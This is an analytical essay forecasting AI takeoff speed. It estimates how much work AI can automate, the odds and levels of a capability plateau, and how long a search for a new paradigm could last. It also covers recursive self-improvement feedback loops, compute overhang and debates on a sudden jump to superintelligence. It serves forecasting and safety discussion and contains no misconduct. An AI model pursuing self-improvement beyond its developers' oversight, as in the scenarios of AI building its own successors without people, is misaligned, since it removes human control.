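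AI adoption across the US economy has risen slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures in the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. This yes-or-no measure counts a firm that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that has reorganised all its work around AI.

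Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report contains the closest measurement to Davidson's. It estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform, weighting tasks by their importance to the job and by Claude's success rate. Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, but its success rate fell as tasks got longer. The estimate still doesn't show whether an employer could profitably replace the people doing those tasks.

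### Bracketing the share

None of these figures measures the economy-wide share of work AI could do, which Davidson uses to time takeoff. The company measurements may overstate that share because they come from an industry unusually well suited to AI and mostly count work that people still supervise. Adoption figures can also understate it, since firms may take years to use what AI can already do.

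Still, a forecaster can set rough limits. One per cent of cognitive tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year. The AI Futures Project's trend implies that the revenue of the frontier AI companies grew fourfold, from about $20 billion in late 2025 to about $80 billion in late 2026. That would be less than 0.2% of the value of cognitive work, or about 1.6% if customers get ten times as much value as they pay for. Counting abilities that nobody uses yet would raise this estimate, and excluding uses that don't replace human work would lower it, so 1% to 2% is a reasonable soft floor for the share of cognitive tasks AI could do.

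The share of AI research that AI can do is a rough ceiling on its share of most other work, because AI research is probably easier to automate. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, so the gain presumably came from better algorithms and training methods. These contribute about 45% of growth in effective compute, according to the yearly rates from Genewein and colleagues, so they must have improved about 2.6 times as fast to produce the whole gain. Davidson's automation formula gives this speedup when AI does between 27% and 61% of the research work. Using METR's full range for the acceleration, 1.3-fold to 3-fold, widens the estimate to between 13% and 78%.

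This calculation treats assistance as partial automation of the work and assumes that doubling research work doubles progress. It is too rough to estimate how much research AI could do alone, but the 26% from Anthropic's index is near the lower end of the narrower range. In Davidson's example, AI can automate 40% of AI research when it can automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. Halving the narrower range in the same way gives about 14% to 31% of the economy's cognitive tasks.

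The share of work AI could readily automate in late 2026 is therefore probably between 2% and 30%. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because most of the economy has fewer checkable tasks than AI research and the 30% figure includes work that AI only assists with. The period that counts as takeoff has probably not started yet, but forecasters can't rule out that it has.

### A plateau below 20%

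AI could stall at 10% of work if it remained unreliable wherever a computer couldn't check its output. It would then do much of the programming, translation, data entry and routine customer service, while people in most other occupations used it as a tool.

The automated work would be worth about $5 trillion a year, or 5% of world output. Spread over ten years, that would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, which economists might struggle to distinguish from the effects of other causes. AI companies could still do well. If they collected a fifth of the value, they would earn $1 trillion a year, close to what Bank of America expects the largest buyers to spend on equipment and buildings in 2027. At a plateau of 2%, a fifth would be only $200 billion a year, and investors would probably cut spending sharply.

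AI laboratories would look much as they did in 2026. Agents would write most of the code and run many of the experiments, and people would choose the questions and check the results. Research might be a quarter automated when the economy was a tenth automated.

Adoption would keep rising for years after AI's abilities stopped improving, because firms would still be catching up with what it could do. A forecaster looking for a plateau should therefore watch tests of unfamiliar and long tasks, since growth in revenue and adoption could hide it.

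A plateau this low would have to begin soon if AI is already between 2% and 30%. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, though METR had little confidence in this conclusion. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away. The recent increase in speed does make an immediate stall less likely, but the extrapolation goes too far because the increase is little evidence of whether AI will acquire the abilities it still lacks.

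### A plateau near 50%

A plateau at 50% could take two forms. AI might do half the tasks in nearly every job, so employers would need fewer people for the same work. Or it might do all the work in jobs that account for half of total pay, and little in the others. The second form seems more likely if partial automation is difficult. It would also be much harder on the people affected, because whole occupations would disappear and their workers would have to compete for jobs in the remaining ones.

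The automated work would be worth about $25 trillion a year at 2020 pay. Cognitive output would at least double under Davidson's automation formula, though physical bottlenecks would limit total output at first. Even a 50% rise in total output over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth. That would more than double the recent rate of about 3%, a change people would notice without benchmarks.

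AI might then do three-quarters of AI research. A lab could run far more experiments, limited mainly by compute, and a fairly small group of people would decide which were worth running. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this kind of case, in which research accelerates substantially before AI can do all of it.

### A plateau near 90%

If AI plateaued at 90% of tasks, the rest might depend on knowledge that people never write down, months of learning in one organisation, or a sense of how physical things behave. Most of today's office workers would have lost most of their tasks. Some would earn high wages for doing what AI couldn't, though competition for that work could keep wages down.

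Economic statistics could understate AI's importance. Davidson expects the share of output paid for automated tasks to shrink after automation, which economists call a Baumol effect. Most spending might then go to tasks that only people could do, even if AI did nine-tenths of the work that people had done in 2020.

The effect on AI research would depend on which abilities AI lacked. If it lacked only an understanding of the physical world, it might do practically all software research, and a long plateau would be hard to explain. If it lacked the judgment to choose promising research directions, the few tasks it couldn't do could include finding the new paradigm. Two plateaus at the same level could therefore last very different amounts of time.

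If AI does plateau, a reasonable starting estimate is about a 20% chance that it does so below 20% automation, 35% between 20% and 75%, and 45% above 75%. The low range gets less weight because AI may soon pass it, and the middle range gets less because partly automated jobs are difficult to run. These weights are judgments, and evidence about which ability AI lacks should change them more than another year of adoption figures should.

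## Estimating how long the search for a new approach would take

If AI does plateau, the search for a new approach could last a few months or several decades. Genewein and colleagues call paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict, but Scott Alexander attempted an estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He concluded that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should assign a 25% chance to somebody finding it within three to five years.

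### Alexander's estimate

The estimate depends on how big the missing advance is. LeCun thinks AGI could come from deep learning but not from language models, which suggests an advance about as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. That suggests an advance as big as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

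Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things typically last about as long again as they already have. If the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next one is *a*/(*a* + *t*).

To derive this, suppose that the present is a random moment between two advances. Then u, the fraction of the interval that has passed, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a years have passed, the whole interval is a/u years long. The remaining wait is therefore longer than t years only if u is less than a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t). Setting this probability to 75%, 50% and 10% gives the 25th percentile (a/3), the median (a) and the 90th percentile (9a) of the remaining wait.

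| Last comparable advance | Years since (a) | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 144 |

Alexander gives the 25th percentiles and medians but leaves out the 90th percentile. The formula behind his 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance by 2029 also gives a 10% chance that it comes after 2107. The average wait under this formula is infinite because very long waits are too likely.

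His figures also count from 2026, while a research pause starts at the plateau. Suppose scaling stops working in 2029. The formula gives a 25% chance that the new paradigm has arrived by then, in which case there is no pause. If it hasn't arrived, 12 years have passed since the transformer and the median remaining wait is 12 years. Combining the two cases gives a median pause of 6 years.

### Whether Lindy's law fits AI

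Alexander defends the rule in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with the example of a passer-by who knows nothing about geysers. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if a sign says the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if the sign says ten minutes ago. He recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance".

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) examines the same formula, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had applied to subjects ranging from Broadway plays to the human species. Caves shows that the random-moment argument works only for someone who doesn't know how long the thing has lasted. Anyone who does know should start from a prior estimate of how long such things last, then rule out lifetimes shorter than its current age. This gives Gott's formula only if the prior probability of a total lifetime T is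 proportional to 1/T². Caves therefore thinks the formula is suitable only where nobody can identify a natural time scale.

Caves tested the rule on his colleagues' dogs. The rule gives every dog an even chance of living to twice its present age, so Caves picked six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live that long. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

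A frontier training run takes months, so a pause of a few weeks is implausible, but AI research has no comparable time scale that limits the longest waits. Estimates of those waits depend heavily on the power of T in the prior. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from other civilisations might last, leaves that power open. If the probability fell as 1/T³ instead of 1/T², the median wait for a transformer-sized advance would drop from 9 years to 3.7, and the 90th percentile from 81 years to 19. One interval is far too little data to choose between the two powers.

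The estimate depends just as much on which past advance is used for comparison. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) and test-time compute (2024). Counting from 2024 gives a median of 2 years, while counting from the first neural networks in the 1950s gives about 70. The transformer and deep learning are better guides to how long a new paradigm would take, because the current paradigm already includes the advances of 2022 and 2024. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the estimate also depends on when the forecast is made. In 2018 the rule would have predicted another transformer-sized advance within about a year, but Alexander's list shows none of that size in the eight years since. The rule would have given a wait that long an 11% chance.

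Another weakness of Alexander's list is that it contains only successes. All its entries led to today's language models, and it omits approaches that failed and fields that never got their next paradigm. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes one such field. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engine until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. A transformer-sized advance might also fail to supply the ability that AI lacks. If each such advance had an even chance of supplying it, AI would need two on average.

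### Harder ideas and more researchers

Researchers usually find the easy ideas first. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Alexander replies that growing fields also attract more researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances about the same. Since the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for a new approach.

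One way to check this is to apply the law to research effort instead of years. Suppose research effort has grown by 25% a year since the transformer was introduced in 2017, and the next advance is no harder to find than the last. The median time to the next advance is then however long it takes to do as much research again as has been done since 2017. The table shows how many years that would take, depending on what happens to research effort after 2026.

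| Research effort after 2026 | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 25% a year | 1.1 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.3 | 3.9 | 35 |
| Falls by half | 2.6 | 7.8 | 70 |

This method gives similar estimates whether the comparable advance is the transformer or deep learning. Counting from 2010 raises the median in the middle row only from 3.9 years to 4.4, because most of the research since 2010 is recent.

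The growth rate of 25% is only illustrative. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff at the frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but most of those people presumably work on the current paradigm. If ideas are getting harder to find, the waits should be longer than the table shows. Alexander's figure of nine years follows if growing effort and growing difficulty exactly cancel out. His claim that this is an upper bound seems too strong, since it requires research effort to keep growing faster than difficulty while AI is not improving.

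### Earlier lulls in AI research

AI has been through two long lulls, which researchers call AI winters. The first followed criticism of the field's early promises. In 1969 the book *Perceptrons* showed that the simplest neural networks could solve only very limited kinds of problem. A network with a single layer can't compute "one or the other but not both", for example. In 1973 the British government's Lighthill report concluded that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers promised. The American and British governments cut funding for AI research.

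*A brief history of AI* (2021) traces the start of this winter to funding cuts in the late 1960s, while *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) places it in the mid-1970s. The winter ended around 1980, so it lasted roughly five to twelve years.

Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, revived AI funding. But they often failed in situations their rules didn't cover, as *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) explains. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) dates the second AI winter to 1987–1993. Ordinary desktop computers displaced the specialised machines that ran expert systems, and some of the companies selling those systems went bankrupt.

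Both lulls lasted roughly as long as Alexander's median of nine years, but they show how long funding stayed low rather than how long it took to find a new approach that worked. Funding returned in 1980 for a method that soon stalled. Modern deep learning arrived in 2010, 43 years after the multi-layer neural network, which Alexander dates to 1967. A forecaster using Lindy's law in 1976 would have expected to wait nine more years, and would have given a 21% chance of waiting at least the 34 years it took.

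The next search would probably be quicker, because researchers waited for hardware and data during much of the 43 years. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* lists large collections of text, more powerful hardware, and better ways to set up and train networks with many layers among the things that eventually overcame the early limits. Developers now have the hardware and text, so they would lack only the idea, unless the new method also needed a kind of data that nobody has collected, such as records of robots handling objects.

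### Candidates that already exist

Alexander thinks the search might be far shorter than nine years. If scaling stalls, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the leading labs try proposals they already have. This is consistent with his Lindy estimate only if the right idea already exists, because that estimate is for an idea nobody has had yet.

Researchers have proposed many new approaches. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI, and describe a large research community trying to add what is missing. Some of this work would extend the current paradigm, for example by giving models a much larger working memory or letting them keep learning after training. Designs such as Mamba and S4 would replace the transformer's attention mechanism. The compute that attention needs grows with the square of the text's length,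 while the compute these designs need grows only in proportion to the length.

The more radical candidates include using reinforcement learning from the start instead of after pretraining, building in an explicit model of the world, and running networks of brain-like "spiking" neurons on special chips. Genewein and colleagues say they can only speculate about what these would achieve. A reader of Astral Codex Ten mentioned a May 2026 paper in which a small laboratory claimed to need 100 to 1,000 times less data and compute. Another reader replied that the paper's importance depended on whether its method still worked at larger scale.

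This is good evidence that candidates exist but weak evidence that one of them works. Smaller laboratories can't compete on scale, so they already have a reason to look for alternatives, and a clearly better method would probably have attracted attention by now. The best counterargument is that a good candidate could be going untested, because some methods may look good only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Alexander argues that the leading companies won't risk such large runs on unproven methods while scaling still brings gains.

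But if candidates need large tests, a few months is too short. A company that had eight serious candidates and could test two at a time, for four months each, would need 16 months to try them all. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a delay of 6 to 12 months, partly hidden from customers because companies could keep improving their existing models.

People may also fail to recognise the right idea when they see it. By Alexander's dates, the multi-layer network was already two years old when *Perceptrons* set out the limits of single-layer ones. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalls dropping out of an AI doctoral programme in 2016, six years after Alexander's date for deep learning, because it looked like a fad.

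A pause of a few months is therefore close to the best case. It seems reasonable to put the chance that a workable method already exists and that somebody proves it within about a year at around 20%. Alexander also argues that a new paradigm could go into use faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to building up scale, which developers have now done.

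### Whether AI could shorten the search

By the time of a plateau, AI may be doing much of the research. Automating half of all research tasks would make research 2 to 8 times as fast, according to Davidson's automation formula. If the formula applied in full, a nine-year search would take between about 1.1 and 4.5 years.

Part of the search can't go that fast, because researchers have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Suppose three of the nine years consist of waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. Even if the other six went eight times faster, the search would take 3.75 years.

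The more cautious figure of 4.5 years may also be too low. It assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over become equally useful on the remaining ones, but engineers who no longer have to write code may not be much help in inventing a new kind of learning.

AI may also be best at finding easy improvements, when a new approach is likely to need harder ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, offer one example. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, averaging about 4% per step. The Decoder reports that each 1% of speedup took people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas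 that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version, and their contributions were small.

If most human effort goes into failed ideas, AI that can try ideas with little effort could be very valuable. But while contestants find out quickly whether a change makes a small model train faster, researchers searching for a new paradigm have no such test, because an early version of the right method might well perform worse than a mature language model.

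If AI can improve only one part of the training process, it would speed up progress only temporarily, by the same logic as Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". During a research pause, AI might be able to speed up coding and running experiments but not coming up with the right idea.

AI models might be unable to invent the concept behind their own successor if they can only recombine concepts that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues call this limit on forming new concepts the abstraction barrier. They imagine a language model trained on as much text as today's, but with scientific knowledge only from before Newton. They doubt that it could derive general relativity, since it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. This is a hypothesis, and no one has run the experiment at scale.

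Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at research judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than starting a new field, but a laboratory would need the same ability to choose among a long list of candidate approaches.

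Companies are paying for more AI help. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000 per researcher. The chart doesn't show how much of the work produced useful results.

### How strong the feedback loop is

If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, work out how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or compute. Three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

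return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in capability from better algorithms

They set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tenfold better algorithms raise the score by about 15 points, so the third quantity is 6.5. A one-point improvement must therefore increase effective research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to speed up research enough to produce another point.

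Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when coding agents had no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to compound growth of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the survey figure very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give 4.4%.

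But an average over 16 points wouldn't show a recent increase. If AI gave no help during the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the result is modest evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining on average, and hardly any evidence about 2027.

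The loop would be broken during a research pause in any case. Better algorithms of the existing kind add little capability at a plateau, so the third quantity in the formula falls towards zero. AI could still help search for a new paradigm, but its help would no longer grow with each new model. A loop that was speeding up before the plateau therefore wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating the search once the plateau began.

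Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar case, in which AI keeps getting better at improving benchmark scores but remains worse at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. They add that this narrow progress could still lead to such breakthroughs. A system optimising only its benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use. That would fill two of the gaps sceptics mention most often.

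### What falling investment would do

A plateau could also lengthen the search by scaring off investors. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how researchers talk to the news media, warns that the collapse of an AI bubble would bring an unpredictably sharp fall in resources. If research effort halved after 2026 instead of staying flat, the median wait in the effort-based calculation would double from 3.9 years to 7.8.

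One reader of Astral Codex Ten expected a worldwide economic crash, with AI capital spending falling by orders of magnitude until a new method revived it. Alexander disagreed, replying that when scaling seemed to hit a wall around 2024, people just waited to see what would happen. He also thought demand for existing AI was high enough to justify more data centres, though he accepted that several years without progress would hurt the economy.

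Which of them is right depends largely on how much work AI can automate when progress plateaus. At 2%, AI companies would earn too little to support their present spending, and a severe crash would be likely. At 50%, they would earn about $5 trillion a year if they captured a fifth of the value of the automated work. They could then pay for a very large search and would have an obvious reason to do so.

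Total spending is a poor measure of how hard people are looking for a new paradigm. Suppose a company devotes 5% of its research budget to alternatives while scaling works. If a plateau halves that budget but persuades the company to spend half of what remains on alternatives, the search gets five times as much money as before. Companies could also still run experiments on the chips they had already bought. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that AI kept progressing between 1997 and 2000 without any major new funding programmes, because computers kept getting more powerful. Falling investment therefore seems most harmful to the search if it drives researchers out of the field or shuts down the laboratories that could run large tests.

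If progress plateaus in the next few years, a median pause of about five years seems reasonable, with a 25% chance of less than two years and a 10% chance of more than 30. This median is between Alexander's nine years and the four years from the effort-based calculation, assuming flat effort. The median should be nearer eight years for a plateau below 20%, because money would be scarce and AI would help less. It should be nearer three years for a plateau above 75%, unless AI still lacks the judgment to find new research directions, in which case it should also be nearer eight.

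## Working out what a research pause does to takeoff speed

Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI reaches 20% automation. If that happens before a nine-year research pause, the pause can lengthen takeoff by nine years, but if it happens after the pause, takeoff can last less than a year.

### Before or after the 20% mark

Suppose AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0 and 50% in year 2. Scaling then stops helping. Researchers need nine years to find a new paradigm, and one year after that AI can automate everything. Takeoff lasts 12 years, which puts it in the slow tail, yet AI goes from 50% to 100% in the final year. At a steady pace, that increase would have taken seven and a half years.

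If scaling instead stops at 10%, the nine-year pause comes before takeoff begins and doesn't count toward its length. If the new method then takes AI from 10% to 100% in a year, takeoff lasts less than a year and belongs in the fast tail. In both cases, people would see a long lull and then a sudden change.

Davidson's measure is least informative when the plateau is close to its 20% starting point. With the same pause and the same one-year finish, a plateau at 21% gives a takeoff of about ten years, while one at 19% gives a takeoff of less than a year, although the technology is almost the same. Choosing a different starting point would create the same problem there. In the first example, measuring from 50% would give a takeoff of ten years, but measuring from 51% would give one of less than a year. Anyone who expects a plateau should therefore forecast how long the last half of the tasks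 will take, as well as the total.

AI could also cross the 20% mark during the pause. Running existing AI gets cheaper every year, so more tasks could become profitable to automate even after the best systems stop improving. If AI were at 15% when the pause began and gained one percentage point a year, it would reach 20% after five years. The remaining four years of the pause would count as part of takeoff, so if takeoff then needed one more year to finish, it would last about five years in total.

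Alexander puts the median wait for an advance as big as the transformer at nine years. With the five-year median suggested above, takeoff in the first example would last eight years instead of 12, but the final year would be just as sudden.

### What happens to economic growth

Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. In the 12-year example, the result depends on how much AI adds to output in the roughly ten years between 50% and 100%.

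Under Davidson's automation formula, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. If AI doubles output over ten years, it multiplies output by 2^(1/10), or about 1.07, each year. Ordinary growth of 3% raises that to about 1.10, so output doubles in seven years, and the test for slow takeoff has not been met when the new method arrives. If AI instead raises output eightfold over the same ten years, output doubles in about three years, and the test is met long before the new method arrives.

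| Gain in output from AI over ten years | Total growth per year | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 9.9 |
| 2 times | 10% | 7.0 |
| 4.2 times | 19% | 4.0 |
| 8 times | 27% | 2.9 |

AI therefore has to multiply output by about 4.2 in ten years to meet the test during the pause. That looks like a lot for AI that can do only half of cognitive work. In ten years, companies could build a great deal of the equipment they needed, but they would also have to reorganise much of the economy. The test would probably not be met before the jump if AI plateaued at 50% of cognitive work, but it could easily be met if the plateau were at 90%.

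The speed of adoption matters as much as the size of the gain. If companies adopted AI fast enough for it to double output by itself in four years instead of ten, total output would double in about three and a half years. That would meet the test early in the pause, even if growth then returned to normal.

Growth after the pause could also make takeoff slow by Christiano's test. Suppose AI reaches 100% of cognitive tasks and output then grows by 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 100% in successive years. Output doubles by the end of the third year, but the first one-year doubling comes in the fifth. Takeoff would count as slow even though AI gained half of all cognitive tasks in a single year. For it to count as fast, AGI would have to transform the economy almost immediately.

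The results are different again if we use Davidson's measure, the ratio between successive doubling times. A seven-year doubling followed directly by a one-year doubling has a ratio of 7, which counts as fast, while a drop from three years to one has a ratio of 3, which is neither fast nor slow. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, his best guess was that the transition would include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, but he gave a probability of more than 20% to at least one ratio above 8. A long pause followed by a sudden finish is one way to get a ratio that high.

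He also measures how long the economy takes to go from 5% annual growth to 20%. If AI doubles output over the ten years, growth passes 5% near the start of the pause and reaches 20% only after the new method arrives, so by this measure takeoff lasts ten years or more. If AI raises output eightfold, growth is already 27% during the pause, and the economic takeoff would be over before anyone had found the method that leads to AGI.

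### Why the finish could be sudden

Companies would have more and better hardware at the end of the pause than at the start. If compute per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same budget buys 38 times as much computing power after nine years (1.5^9), or about 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). In the 12-year example, with a gap of 4 OOMs and growth of 1 OOM a year, 2 OOMs would remain when scaling stopped. If the new method also needed about 2 OOMs more compute, the compute overhang would provide most of it at once.

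After a plateau, a company could also scale up training by giving its largest run a bigger share of the world's chips. Heavy spending in the 2020s is raising that share, which leaves less room to increase it later, but a plateau would partly reverse this. Companies would have little reason to pay for enormous training runs that brought no improvement, so they would use more of their chips to serve customers. If the largest run's share fell to a tenth of its old level, a company could gain another order of magnitude of training compute just by reassigning chips.

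How much hardware accumulates depends on where the plateau falls. If it falls at 50%, AI companies would have customers to serve and money to spend, so the overhang could be very large. If it falls at 2%, investors might cut spending by 90%. Even after nine years of better chips, annual purchases would then provide only about four times as much computing power as before. The new method might also need special chips or data that nobody had collected, which would make the existing hardware less useful.

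Money and customers would already be in place too. By the end of a pause at 50%, investors would have known for a decade what AI was worth, and companies would have rebuilt much of their work around it. Some could adopt a better system by replacing one model with another.

AI systems that can do research would also already be available when the new method arrived. AI that plateaued at 50% might do three-quarters of AI research, which by Davidson's formula makes research between 4 and 64 times as fast. Improvements to the new method that would take people four years would then take between three weeks and one year. Three weeks is unrealistic, because researchers would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

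### Byrnes's argument for a very short last step

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the final stage would be sudden even without most of this help. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence. He expects somebody to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that these models lack, and then to need very little further work to get to superintelligence.

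Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its wrinkled outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. The genome, which is fairly small, has to hold the instructions for the whole brain, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that a compact and very general learning method exists and that nobody has worked out how to copy it.

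He estimates that going from the first clearly impressive version of this method to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, whereas he says the scenario *AI 2027* assumes that a similar step takes millions of person-years. He expects the transition to take at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

Byrnes expects such a short step because he thinks most of the difficulty comes before it. Language models learn by imitating human-written text, so they become useful early but struggle to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any person then takes little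 more. The new method would also attract little attention until it could do things that language models couldn't. Byrnes argues that by then, developers would have solved nearly all the problems between it and superintelligence.

He challenges anyone who expects a gradual finish to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for the missing details in about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

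Byrnes guesses that the method needs so little compute that a single gaming graphics card could both train and run a human-level system. If he is right, compute wouldn't be the bottleneck, and existing chips could run hundreds of millions of such systems as soon as the first one worked. This overhang is much larger than the 1.6 OOMs above, but the estimate depends on his views about what the brain computes, which few researchers share.

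Byrnes counts his two years from when the new method first does something impressive, so they aren't a forecast of takeoff as Davidson measures it. If language models had already automated half of all cognitive tasks by then, the two years would be only the end of a long takeoff. But he expects language models to have much less effect than that, and the new method to arrive in a world not very different from today's. In that case, nearly all of takeoff would fall within his two years.

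### Why the new method could start weak

A critic who answered Byrnes in detail expected the new method to appear first in a weaker form, which developers would combine with language models. Progress might then speed up without a sudden jump. A method with a simple core can also be slow to develop. A 30-page guide could explain most of how a modern language model works, but today's systems still took years of research.

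The critic suggests that efficiency is the bottleneck. The first version might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses over a lifetime to match the best experts, and reducing that would take time. More than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would probably use a much larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research. The critic also expects an overhang to matter, because large data centres left over from the language-model era would shorten this stage.

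The critic uses the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned Go by self-play, to estimate how much more compute a system might need after reaching human level. Ten times more compute raised the program's strength by an estimated 2 to 4 standard deviations among human players. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, about 5.5 standard deviations, would therefore take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, the critic expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations when systems are matching the best people. At that rate, the whole distance would take about 4.6 OOMs of compute, and an overhang of 1.6 OOMs would cover only about a third of it.

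Byrnes doubts that combining the two methods would help. He imagines giving a thoughtful person a module that made her repeat whatever she had heard others say in the same situation, and expects it would interfere with her understanding. He thinks that as long as a system relied on imitation, it would be no better than a language model. The critic answered that people learn partly from the example of others, and that developers could find some use for human data even if the brain's algorithm doesn't use it that way.

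This exchange doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has the new method to test. The critic's position seems somewhat stronger, since developers would have strong reasons to get early value from a promising method and plenty of existing systems to combine it with. But Byrnes could be right about one method even if most new methods start weak. Another commenter argued that evolution must have built the brain in steps that were each useful, so a partial copy should partly work. However, researchers may not copy the parts in the order they evolved, and a partial copy may then do nothing useful, just as a modern steam engine rebuilt piece by piece may not run until the last piece goes in.

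Byrnes compared language models to pre-AlphaGo Go programs, which played fairly well but soon fell far behind. The critic pointed out that this comparison implies something much closer to the 12-year example than to Byrnes's own scenario. Language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, and a new method using vast amounts of compute would then overtake the best people within a year or two.

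### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over the same question in 2021. Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this wording disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact at a later date than he did, and earlier only relative to superintelligence.

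The two ways of counting give different results when there is a research pause. In the 12-year example, AI has a large impact ten years before AGI, as Christiano would expect of a slow takeoff, but the pause doesn't bring that impact closer to the present. The pause is also an exception to Davidson's rule that a slower takeoff goes with an earlier AGI when the compute requirement is fixed, because it delays AGI by the same nine years that it adds to takeoff.

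In the debate that followed, one commenter compared AI progress with transport. Breeders made horses much faster during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but anyone who forecast the future of transport or war from that progress was badly wrong, because cars and aircraft replaced horses. Christiano agreed that a faster-improving technology often overtakes an older one, but said that it usually starts out worse, and that there were many poor cars before good ones.

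Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that few people invested in cars while cars were still poor, which left a lot of room for rapid improvement once investors moved their money into them. The change would have seemed sudden to an investor in horses, even though the car's own development may have been gradual. This fits a research pause well, because the best early versions of the new method might already exist in small laboratories while the leading companies are still paying for language models.

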